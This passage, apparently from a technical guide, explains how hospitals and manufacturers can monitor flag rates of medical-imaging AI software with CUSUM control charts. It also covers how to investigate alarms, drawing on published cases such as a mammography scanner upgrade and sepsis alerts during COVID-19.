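No single day reaches the Shewhart limit of 14.5%, but the CUSUM raises an alarm on day 10. The sum that tracks decreases never exceeds 0.5.

The chart also helps date the change and estimate its size. The sum was last at zero on day 4, so the best guess is that the rate rose on day 5. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the new average as the baseline plus *k* standard deviations, plus the final sum divided by the number of days since it was last at zero. Here that is 40 + 3 + 36/6 = 49 flags a day, or 12.25%. Whoever investigates the alarm can check what else changed at the hospital around day 5. After the investigation, the hospital resets the sum to zero.

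### False alarms and delay

Two averages describe how well a chart works. The average time between false alarms is how long the chart runs before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The average detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. Raising *h* lengthens both, so reducing false alarms also slows detection.

The textbook chapter gives both averages for a Shewhart chart and for a two-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The table below adds the effect of each change on a flag rate with a 10% baseline.

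| Change in standard deviations | In points, 400 cases a day | In points, 40 cases a day | Days to alarm, Shewhart | Days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, and hospitals can run both charts together. An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent days more weight, performs about as well as the CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate.

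Even if false alarms are 465 days apart on average, the chance of at least one in a year of 250 working days is about 40%.

Small hospitals take much longer to detect the same change. A rise from 10% to 11.5% is one standard deviation at 400 cases a day, and the CUSUM detects it in about 10 days. At 40 cases a day, the same rise is only a third of a standard deviation. An approximation from Bourazas puts the delay at about 94 days with the same settings, and still at about 60 days if the hospital retunes *k* and *h* for the smaller change while keeping the same false-alarm rate.

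A chart can be made more sensitive just after installation or a software update, when a fault is more likely, by starting the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero. If a change of one standard deviation is present from the start, this cuts the average delay in detecting it from 10.4 days to 6.35. The time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

No value of *h* is right for every monitor. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for clinical risk models, tested several limits on 48 artificial shifts, in windows of 1,200 patients. Doubling the limit cut false alarms more than fivefold, and detections fell only from 41 to 38. But the average delay before an alarm rose from about 1,800 patients to about 3,400, all of whom received scores from a degraded model. The study recommends no default and advises users to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then calibrate the limit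 on data from their own patients. DIDSR's *AIM-CU*, a free tool from researchers at the FDA, takes an acceptable false-alarm rate from the user and calculates the chart settings and the expected delay.

### When the standard tables are too optimistic

The run lengths in the table apply only if the user knows the true baseline. A hospital that estimates its baseline from 20 days of data will typically be off by about 0.22 standard deviations. With an error of that size, the average time between false alarms falls from 465 days to about 165.

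The tables also assume that each day is independent of the last. If high days tend to follow high days, the CUSUM counts the same disturbance several times. Bourazas shows that a chart designed to run 200 days between false alarms runs only 38 when the correlation between successive days is 0.5. The usual remedy is to model how each day depends on earlier ones and apply the CUSUM to the differences between the observed values and the model's predictions.

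Finally, the tables assume a bell-shaped distribution, which fits small counts poorly. With 40 cases a day and a 10% baseline, the upper Shewhart limit is 9.7 flags. Chance pushes the count to 10 or more about once in 200 days, while the bell curve predicts once in 740. A CUSUM designed for counts avoids the approximation by adding up each day's flags minus an allowance. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% at this hospital, the allowance is 4.94 flags a day, between the 4 expected before the change and the 6 expected after it.

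### Tests on the Emory mammograms

Researchers at the FDA and several American universities ran the most relevant test of CUSUM for a marker rate or flag rate. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) monitored breast-cancer detection software on the public Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. One of their measures was the test negativity rate, which is one minus the flag rate. The chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in this rate in about 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms.

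The 5 days are close to what theory predicts for any measure. A CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4 should take about 4.7 days to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The size of that shift in percentage points depends on a hospital's daily case volume. With a 10% flag rate, 1.5 standard deviations is 2.25 points at 400 cases a day but 7.1 points at 40, so the smaller hospital gets its alarm in 5 days only if the flag rate rises to about 17% or falls to about 3%.

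The 2026 study also reports that 40 cases a day were enough to set the chart so that it gave almost no false alarms over 60 days and still detected changes after a short delay. It found the chart fairly robust to distributions that are not bell-shaped, provided the user tunes it to small shifts.

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, an earlier conference paper from 2024 by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, explains how the group simulated drift. They started with 12,800 screening examinations without cancer, one per patient. For 60 simulated days, they ran 100 examinations a day through an algorithm that had won a public mammography AI competition. For the next 60 days, they first passed the images through a median filter, which smooths out noise, as a hospital might if it changed its image processing. The algorithm's specificity rose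 from 83.7% to 87.6%. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random selections.

| *h* | *k* | Average detection delay (days) | Average time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 | No false alarms |

A hospital with 100 examinations a day should expect somewhat slower detection. The 2024 paper gives the standard deviation of daily specificity as 2.5 points, which makes the change about 1.6 standard deviations, but the formula for 100 independent examinations gives 3.7 points. The paper does not explain the difference, though counting images instead of examinations could produce it. At 3.7 points, the change would be about 1.1 standard deviations, and the chart with *h* = 4 and *k* = 0.5 would take about 8 days to detect it.

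The false-alarm figures also look optimistic. No simulation ran for more than 60 days before the change, so the researchers estimated the longer intervals by dividing the total days monitored by the number of false alarms. For a two-sided chart with *h* = 4 and *k* = 0.5, standard theory gives about 170 days between false alarms, not 285.

### A changed rate is not changed accuracy

Because every examination in the 2024 simulation was free of cancer, the specificity and the test negativity rate were equal. A hospital that monitored only its flag rate would have received an alarm when the rate fell from 16.3% to 12.4%, but it would not have known whether the change was good or bad. The filter reduced false positives, but a simulation without cancers cannot show whether it also blurred small cancers so that the algorithm missed them.

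The same kind of chart can monitor accuracy directly if diagnoses are available. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied a CUSUM to a model's sensitivity on the Emory data. After 100 batches, the researchers began adding more women aged 80 or over and more Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, two groups on which the model performed poorly. The chart quickly detected the lasting fall in sensitivity, after a few early false alarms.

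*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested monitoring methods on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that a model's performance alone was a poor proxy for changes in the data. A hospital may therefore have reason to monitor both performance and the data.

### Adjusting for the patients

An ordinary CUSUM raises an alarm even when the flag rate changes only because the mix of patients has changed. A risk-adjusted CUSUM accounts for such changes by comparing each result with the result expected for that patient. An early use was monitoring surgeons' results, since some surgeons operate on sicker patients than others.

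Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied this method to chest X-ray software. FAMOS is part of a commercial platform from Newton's Tree, a London company that some of the researchers belong to. It processes data inside each hospital and shares only summaries. The researchers installed it at two large NHS trusts in Britain and ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images, so the study simulated monitoring and did not affect any patient's care. They also tracked how often human readers accepted the software's findings. The results for the software's outputs cover only 898 images from one site, because the platform had deleted the other site's raw data after 30 days.

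For every finding that a product can report, such as a mass or a calcified aorta, the researchers used baseline cases to build a statistical model. It predicts the probability, *p*, that the software will report the finding in a patient of a given age and sex. Each new image then adds a score to the chart:

- log[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if the software reports the finding,
- log[1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if it does not.

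*R* is the factor by which the odds of a finding are multiplied in the change the chart is designed to detect. The researchers ran one chart with *R* = 2, to detect software reporting a finding too often, and another with *R* = 0.5, to detect software reporting it too rarely. Doubling the odds would raise an expected rate of 10% to about 18%, and halving them would lower it to about 5%.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and it measures how much better the result fits the changed odds than the expected ones. With *R* = 2 and an expected probability of 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. With an expected probability of 40%, the changes are only 0.36 and 0.34. A calcified aorta is therefore weaker evidence of a problem in an 85-year-old, where it is more expected, than in a 40-year-old.

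The chart for under-reporting needs many images to show that the software has started to miss a rare finding. If the expected probability is 1%, each negative result adds only 0.005, so the chart needs at least hundreds of images.

No standard table covers patients with such different probabilities, so the researchers set the alarm limits by simulation. For each finding, they generated 5,000 artificial sequences in which nothing changed and chose the limit that about 5% of the sequences crossed. An alternative is to fix the average time between false alarms. Steiner and Woodall, for example, used a limit of 2.9 for surgeons whose patients had a 5% death rate, which gives about one false alarm per 1,300 patients.

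Most of the FAMOS charts stayed within their limits, but four raised alarms:

| Product | Finding | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | Diffuse upper airspace opacity | Reported too often |
| Vendor 1 | Aortic arch calcification | Reported too rarely |
| Vendor 1 | Unfolded aorta | Reported too rarely |
| Vendor 2 | Mediastinal mass | Reported too often |

It is unclear whether any of these alarms reflects a real change in the software's behaviour. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, which rules out one common cause. The adjustment covered only age and sex, as Luis and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers selected images to represent inpatients and outpatients, different projections and different seasons. If the mix of these varied over the sequence, the rate of a finding could change even if the software worked as before. The study did not compare any of the four signals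 with a diagnosis, so the extra mediastinal masses could be false positives or real masses.

### Many charts at once

Chance could also explain all four alarms. The researchers ran two charts for every finding of each product and did not correct for the number of charts. If each chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the charts are independent, 20 charts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Eighty charts, enough for 40 findings, would produce four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues concede that some of their signals may be due to chance.

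The problem grows when monitoring is continuous. A 5% chance of a false alarm over 898 images corresponds to roughly one false alarm per 17,500 images on a single chart. With 80 charts, the rate rises to roughly one per 220 images, a number a busy hospital could reach within days. Splitting the data by age group, sex or scanner multiplies the number of charts again. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, warn that monitoring subgroups requires accounting for multiple testing, and that it is unclear how much statistical power would remain.

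A manufacturer that monitors only one flag rate per hospital can correct for the number of hospitals with a tolerable increase in detection delay. Suppose it has 100 hospitals and uses the CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 at each. Each chart gives a false alarm every 465 days on average, so the manufacturer will have one every four or five days. Reducing this to one per working year across all hospitals requires each chart to average 25,000 days between false alarms, which means raising *h* to about 9. False alarms then become more than 50 times rarer, while the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation rises from about 10 days to about 18.

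Another option is to combine many measures into one score. Luis and colleagues cite CheXstray, a system that uses the technical data stored with each image, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed numerical description of the image. It compares these features with reference data over a sliding time window, then standardises the differences and combines them into a single measure of drift. This leaves one chart to watch, but an alarm does not by itself show which feature changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* also points out that sliding windows tend to be worse than CUSUM at detecting small, gradual shifts.

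There is some evidence that a combined score relates to accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested a similar score, MMC+, on chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For most findings, shifts of more than three standard deviations from the usual area under the ROC curve were more common when the score was outside its normal range. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and oedema (fluid in the lungs) were exceptions. The comparison counted both rises and falls, so a high score was a sign that accuracy had become less predictable, not necessarily that it had fallen.

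## Finding out whether a deviation is a real problem

When a control chart raises an alarm, the marker rate or flag rate has probably changed, but the software may still be working properly. A counting error, a change in the patients or chance could also cause the alarm. Investigators rule out these causes one at a time. Most investigations will not find a fault, because faults are rare.

### How many alarms are real

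Assume that a fault is present in 1% of site-months, a site-month being one month at one hospital. The monitor detects 80% of these faults, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the months without a fault. In 10,000 site-months the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, come from a fault. Most flags in breast screening are false positives for the same reason. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar result for alerts about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

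The share of monitoring alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumptions. If the false-alarm rate is 1% instead of 5%, about 45% of alarms are real. If the rate stays at 5% but faults are present in 5% of site-months, which might be realistic just after a scanner upgrade, the share is about 46%. An alarm therefore deserves more attention when something at the hospital has recently changed.

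A second alarm the next month would raise the chance of a fault from 14% to 72%, assuming that any fault lasts and that false alarms happen purely by chance. But a change in the patients can also last, so a repeated alarm is much better evidence against chance than against a harmless cause such as this.

At these rates, a manufacturer that monitors 100 hospitals would have about 69 alarms a year, and about ten would be real. It can't ask radiologists to review cases after every alarm, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work.

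### Counts, versions and thresholds

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, present the consensus of an expert group that Britain's medical device regulator convened. They suggest first checking whether accuracy has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally reviewing how doctors label disease. A manufacturer that is still waiting for diagnoses can't take the first step, so it has to start with records that it or the hospital already has.

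When the flag rate at a hospital with 400 cases a day rises from 10% to about 12%, the first check is whether the monitor is counting the right cases. Suppose 100 of the 400 cases normally come from a mobile unit with a flag rate of 4%, and the other 300 come from the main site, where the rate is 12%. If the mobile unit's images stop reaching the software, the hospital's rate rises to 12% although nothing has changed at the main site. Duplicates can have a similar effect. If the software counts ten flagged examinations twice, the usual 40 flags in 400 cases become 50 in 410, or 12.2%.

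The hospital can find missing and duplicated examinations by comparing the software's list with its image archive. If every eligible examination appears exactly once, these errors can't explain the rise. For a marker rate, the hospital should also check whether the number of images per examination has changed, because extra views give the software more places to mark.

The next check is whether anyone has changed the software or its threshold. British rules in force since October 2024 require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the inventory must contain the company, the product, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version entered use. A chart can often date a change to within a few days, so a year is too imprecise. A more useful log would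 give the exact date of every update and every threshold setting.

If the version and threshold are the same as in the baseline period, the investigators can rule out a planned change to the product, but not yet an unrecorded one. The inventory also covers only software that helps interpret images, so it may not list a scanner upgrade.

### Splitting the rate by scanner, site and date

A change on one scanner is easier to see when investigators calculate that scanner's rate separately. If the hospital has four equally busy scanners and only one caused the rise from 10% to 12%, that scanner's rate must have risen to 18%. The hospital's two-point rise is 1.3 standard deviations of its daily rate, while the scanner's eight-point rise, at 100 cases a day, is 2.7 standard deviations.

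The pattern also narrows down the cause:

- If one scanner changes and the others do not, a new AI version or threshold is an unlikely cause, provided all the scanners use the same installation. The investigators should look at that scanner's settings, software and patients.
- If every scanner changes on the same day, the cause is probably something they share, such as the AI software, its threshold or the system that sends it images.
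- If the rate rises slowly over several months at many sites, a sudden software change is unlikely. A change in the patients or a gradual change in equipment is more plausible.

Some scanners will differ by chance if the investigators divide the data in enough ways. A difference is more convincing if it begins on the date of a known change or appears again in the following weeks.

### Human readers and case mix

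Another check is to compare the software's flag rate with the recall rate of radiologists who read the same cases. If both rise, the patients may have more disease or the images may have become harder to read. If only the software's rate rises, more visible disease is a less likely explanation.

Comparison with the human recall rate requires readers who have not seen the software's marks. A steady recall rate also doesn't prove that the images are unchanged, because radiologists may easily ignore a difference in contrast that raises the software's scores.

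To check the case mix, the investigators can calculate the flag rate that they would expect from the current patients. Suppose that during the baseline period the software flagged 16% of women at their first screen and 8% at later screens. With 25% first screens, the overall rate was

0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%.

If first screens now make up half of all examinations, the expected rate is

0.50 × 16% + 0.50 × 8% = 12%.

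Case mix would then explain the whole rise. Unchanged rates of 16% and 8% in the two groups would confirm this. If both groups' rates have risen, something else has changed. This calculation only accounts for characteristics that the hospital records, so it could miss the effect of a new referral policy that brings in sicker patients of the same age.

In screening, higher prevalence alone rarely explains a large rise in the flag rate. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the flag rate would reach 30% only if a quarter of the women had cancer.

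### Rerunning old images and reviewing new marks

To test the software separately from the patients and scanners, a hospital can record the software's scores for a fixed set of images at installation, then run the same images again after an alarm. If the scores match apart from rounding, the cause probably lies in the newer images or patients. If they differ, the software, its settings or the computer it runs on must have changed.

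The images in a fixed test set should enter the system at the same point as images from patients, or the test could miss a fault in an earlier processing step. A fixed set can't test the scanner, because its images have already been acquired. To test a change in the scanner's software, a hospital that has kept the raw data could process the same exposures with the old and new versions and compare the AI's scores.

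The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of an audit carried out after an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT. The audit compared the results of both versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. Because the scans were identical, the new version must have caused these differences. The comparison alone does not show which version was more accurate.

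The most expensive check is to have radiologists review a sample of the new marks. When a flag rate rises from 10% to 15%, about a third of the current flags are above the baseline number, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. The reviewers therefore need a second sample from the baseline period, and ideally should not know which period each case comes from. If marks on skin folds or surgical clips have become much more common, the software is probably producing more false positives. If the extra marks are on plausible lesions, disease may have become more common or the software more sensitive.

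When the marker rate falls, the remaining marks are less informative, so reviewers need to look at unflagged cases, especially those that a radiologist considered suspicious.

### The Scottish mammography upgrade

A Scottish study by Clarisse de Vries and colleagues, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, shows how several of these checks can lead to the cause of a deviation. The researchers ran stored images from 55,916 NHS Grampian screening examinations through Mia, a breast-screening product from Kheiron Medical Technologies that scores each examination from 0 to 1. The women screened were aged about 50 to 70 and attended between April 2016 and March 2019. The study was retrospective, so the radiologists never saw Mia's results, and the results did not affect any woman's care.

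At Kheiron's factory threshold of 0.1117, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95, so the main problem was the threshold, as in Google's trial. All five mammography units were Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and nobody had previously evaluated Mia on images from that model. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on other machines, including the older Hologic Lorad Selenia.

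To correct the threshold, the researchers gave Kheiron a calibration sample of 16,204 examinations. The company chose a threshold of 0.2938, where sensitivity and specificity were most nearly equal. When the researchers applied this threshold month by month, they found a second problem. On four of the units, Mia's recall rate jumped at a particular date and stayed high.

The researchers checked the headers of the image files, which record technical details such as the machine and its software version, and found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Unit 4 received the upgrade in about September 2016, and units 1, 2 and 3 followed in about February, March and May 2019. A fifth unit, which was mobile, was not upgraded during the study.

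| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The AI can't have caused the jumps, because the researchers used the same version of Mia throughout. A change in the region's population or screening policy is an unlikely cause, since it would have affected the units at about the same time, and the jumps were more than two years apart. Cancer hadn't become more common either. Judging by the counts behind the first reader's accuracy, screening found cancer in 0.84% of women before the upgrades and 0.64% after. The first reader's monthly range widened a little, but some of the later months had few examinations. The lowest value was 7 recalls among 282 women and the highest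 was 13 among 164.

The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, even though the researchers did not process the same exposures with both software versions. They also did not identify which image feature affected Mia, and the upgrade included several enhancements that could have changed how the images looked.

The factory threshold was already far too low for these machines before the upgrade, so the upgrade does not explain why it flagged 47.7% of women. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 examinations came after an upgrade. Even if Mia had flagged all of them, it would still have had to flag at least 16,415 of the other 45,660, or 36%, to reach that rate. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance merges the two problems. It describes a site already using the AI, where the recall rate tripled to nearly 50% after the upgrade. In the study, the tripling occurred with the interim threshold,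 and the 47.7% came from the factory threshold.

### What separate thresholds achieved

Kheiron then calculated separate thresholds, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The examinations after the upgrade included few cancers, so the researchers supplied 35 more from unit 4 to make the second threshold less sensitive to chance. They tested both thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used for calibration.

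| | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, factory threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 of 303 (98.3%) | 52.1% |
| Mia, separate thresholds | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 of 303 (91.4%) | 87.6% |
| First reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 of 303 (86.1%) | 95.2% |

The new thresholds removed 16,033 recalls but caused Mia to miss 21 cancers it had previously flagged, or about 760 fewer recalls for each additional cancer missed. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the screening service had not detected when the women attended.

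A recall rate of 13.0% was still more than twice the first reader's, and the British standard for screening with two readers is below 9%. The rate was high largely because of how the threshold was chosen. Nearly all recalls in screening are false positives, so a threshold that makes specificity roughly equal to a sensitivity of about 90% will produce a recall rate of about 10% or more. A service that wanted fewer recalls would have to raise the threshold and accept lower sensitivity.

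Smaller differences between the units remained, with recall rates from 11.9% to 15.5%. A new threshold can bring the flag rate back to normal without restoring lost sensitivity, and the study can't show whether Mia detected cancers equally well after the upgrade. Nearly all of unit 4's images came from the newer software, and Mia flagged 26 of that unit's 31 cancers (84%), compared with 251 of 272 (92%) on the other units. With only 31 cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

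### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

A large rise in alerts at American hospitals in early 2020 had a different likely cause, a change in the patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The model does not analyse images, but its alert rate works like a flag rate. The researchers counted an alert when a patient scored at least 6, up to one per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

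| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after first case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share more than doubled, although the number of alerts rose by only 43%. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many lower-risk patients from the denominator. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the original 953 alerts would have made up 14% of the remaining patients. The loss of low-risk patients could explain at most about five points of the 11-percentage-point rise. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day, which fits the arrival of more seriously ill patients.

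Wong and colleagues conclude that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the higher share. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so a fall in accuracy could also have contributed. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many. Even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short. Hospitals had also designed many of their responses to alerts for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not suit patients with COVID-19. A hospital can therefore have good reason to pause an alert without evidence that the software is faulty.

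### A change in the images without an obvious fall in accuracy

Chest X-rays from the same period show that a monitor can correctly detect a change even when average accuracy stays nearly the same. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Ontario, to test a model that looks for 14 findings. COVID-19 produced a pattern in the lungs that had been uncommon before March 2020, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

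The drift monitor combined a numerical summary of each image with the model's outputs, and compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the findings, remained fairly stable. If the hospitals had switched off the software because of the drift alarm alone, they would have done so without evidence from this average that it had become less accurate.

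The stable average is only limited reassurance. The diagnoses came from a language-processing program applied to the radiologists' reports, so errors in the reports or the program could have hidden a decline. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. In separate experiments with artificial changes in the patients, accuracy for individual findings changed more than the averages. The area under the ROC curve can also stay the same while the share of patients above a fixed threshold changes, as happened in Google's trial.

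The drift monitor was more sensitive to some changes in the patient mix than to others. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. With samples of 500, it did not detect even large increases in the share of men. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients have become older should therefore check their ages directly.

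Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed under controlled conditions in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that a detectable change need not be harmful. A neural network converts an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers and calculates its final scores from them. The researchers altered these numbers in a way that mathematically could not affect the scores. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six such tests, while a monitor of the scores raised none. The alarms reflected a real change, but it was irrelevant to the patients because the model's predictions stayed the same.

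They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and tested two models on each version. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the score monitor in 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities was a useful guide to how much the error in those probabilities grew, but a poor guide to how much the models' ranking of patients worsened.

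These results give a manufacturer some reason to take a change in scores more seriously than a change in images alone, but they do not establish that every change in a flag rate is harmful. Both models also fell short of the researchers' minimum area under the ROC curve of 0.75 on the new data, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. Two further models that met a quality requirement gave similar results in the tests with unchanged scores. Badea and colleagues suggest checking image acquisition and processing after an alarm about the internal numbers. When an alarm is tied to harm, they suggest considering human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

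### When to suspend, review or carry on

Suspending the software after every alarm would usually do more harm than good. Under the assumptions that give a figure of 14% for real alarms, a manufacturer with 100 hospitals would switch off working software about 59 times a year to stop about ten faults, and patients would lose any benefit from the software each time. Suspending it before the investigation is complete needs a further reason, such as a very large change or a use in which errors reach patients without a radiologist checking them.

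Rotalinti and colleagues recommend judging a change by its speed, size, cause and possible impact. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system may justify suspending the system temporarily and investigating urgently. For a slow, small change in a screening system, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The Royal College of Radiologists lists closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses, and leaves hospitals to set the limits according to clinical risk.

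Applied to a marker rate or flag rate, these principles lead to roughly the following responses:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The rate returns to normal after correction of missing or duplicated cases | Repair the data feed. Check whether any patients' images went unanalysed. |
| Case mix accounts for the change, rates within patient groups are steady and the fixed images receive the same scores | Continue using the software and record the explanation. Check that staff can handle the number of flags. |
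| The change begins with a scanner upgrade | Review flagged and unflagged cases from that scanner before deciding on a new threshold. Suspend the software there if the number of flags is unmanageable or cancers are being missed. |
| The fixed images receive different scores and nobody planned an update | Suspend the software until the manufacturer has found the cause. |
| The rate falls sharply without explanation, and no radiologist reads the unflagged cases | Suspend the software at once, or have radiologists read all cases during the investigation. |
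| The change is small, no check finds a cause and radiologists read every case | Continue with closer monitoring and review a sample of cases. |

A fall in the marker rate can be more urgent than a rise of the same size, because missing flags can delay treatment and staff may welcome the lighter workload without asking why. Extra flags cause work, anxiety and unnecessary tests, but people usually notice them quickly.

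How a hospital uses the software matters as much as the size of the change. If Mia had been live with the interim threshold, a rise from about 10% to 30% would have meant 200 additional flags per 1,000 women. A hospital might tolerate that for a few days while it investigates, provided a radiologist decides on every recall. If a flag leads directly to a recall, the hospital should immediately stop using the flags from the upgraded unit. It could keep the software running on the other units, because their rates had not changed.

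## What a steady rate can hide

A steady flag rate shows that the software's output has stayed the same, but not that the software still finds as many cancers. The DeepHealth study by Onieva and colleagues found a steady rate across 303,222 screening examinations from 66 US clinical settings between May 2021 and April 2022. The triage software can run at three thresholds, and for each one the researchers calculated the share of examinations flagged as suspicious every month. At each threshold, no two months differed by more than 1.5 percentage points, and the standard deviations of the monthly shares were 0.41, 0.21 and 0.19 points. The researchers concluded that "no significant model drift was observed".

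They define drift as a change in the model's behaviour, and by that definition the conclusion is reasonable. A sudden doubling of the flag rate across all settings would have been obvious. However, the study did not compare the output with diagnoses, so it provides no direct evidence about sensitivity or specificity. It also pooled all 66 settings, so if the flag rate at one setting of average size had doubled from 10% to 20%, the pooled rate would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

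### One measured rate, three unknowns

The flag rate equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Without diagnoses, a manufacturer knows only the flag rate, not the prevalence, sensitivity or specificity. Many combinations of these three produce the same flag rate, as in the following examples for 100,000 screening examinations.

| Situation | Cancers present | Cancers flagged | False positives | Flag rate |
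|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 600 | 540 | 9,940 | 10.48% |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 89.88% | 600 | 420 | 10,060 | 10.48% |
| Twice the prevalence, sensitivity 45%, specificity 89.94% | 1,200 | 540 | 9,940 | 10.48% |
| Software ignores the images and flags women at random | 600 | 63 | 10,417 | 10.48% |

When prevalence doubles and sensitivity halves, even the number of cancers flagged stays the same. The software in the last example is useless, although its flag rate is exactly what the manufacturer expects.

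Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. More examinations make the estimate of the flag rate more precise, but they can't show which combination produced that rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing separately for changed data and for a fall in performance. The second test needs post-deployment diagnoses.

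Some methods try to estimate deterioration without diagnoses by using more than the flag rate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that raises few alarms for harmless changes and detects harmful ones about as well as established methods. Such methods may well be better than a simple count, but they depend on assumptions about how images relate to disease. If two groups of patients have identical images and different diagnoses, no calculation on the images alone can distinguish them. Badea and colleagues note that these estimates can fail when errors change but the measured proxy does not, and warn against treating stable output as proof of safety.

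### How long a loss of sensitivity can stay hidden

Suppose prevalence stays at 0.6% and specificity at 90%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. The software now misses half of all cancers instead of one in ten. The flag rate falls only from 10.48% to 10.24%, because so few examinations contain a cancer.

The number of examinations needed to detect this fall depends on how often the monitor should succeed. For an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a baseline that is known exactly, it is approximately

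*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1048 × 0.8952 / 0.0024² ≈ 128,000.

Among 128,000 women, about 768 have cancer. The software would flag 691 of them at the old sensitivity and 384 at the new one, so about 307 more cancers will have gone unflagged by the time the monitor is likely to detect the drop.

DeepHealth's software processed about 25,000 examinations a month, so it would reach 128,000 in about five months. A site that reads 1,000 a month would need almost 11 years. The five-month figure also applies only if sensitivity falls at all 66 settings at once. A fault at one setting would have to be detected from that setting's own data, which would take about 28 years at the average setting's volume of about 380 examinations a month.

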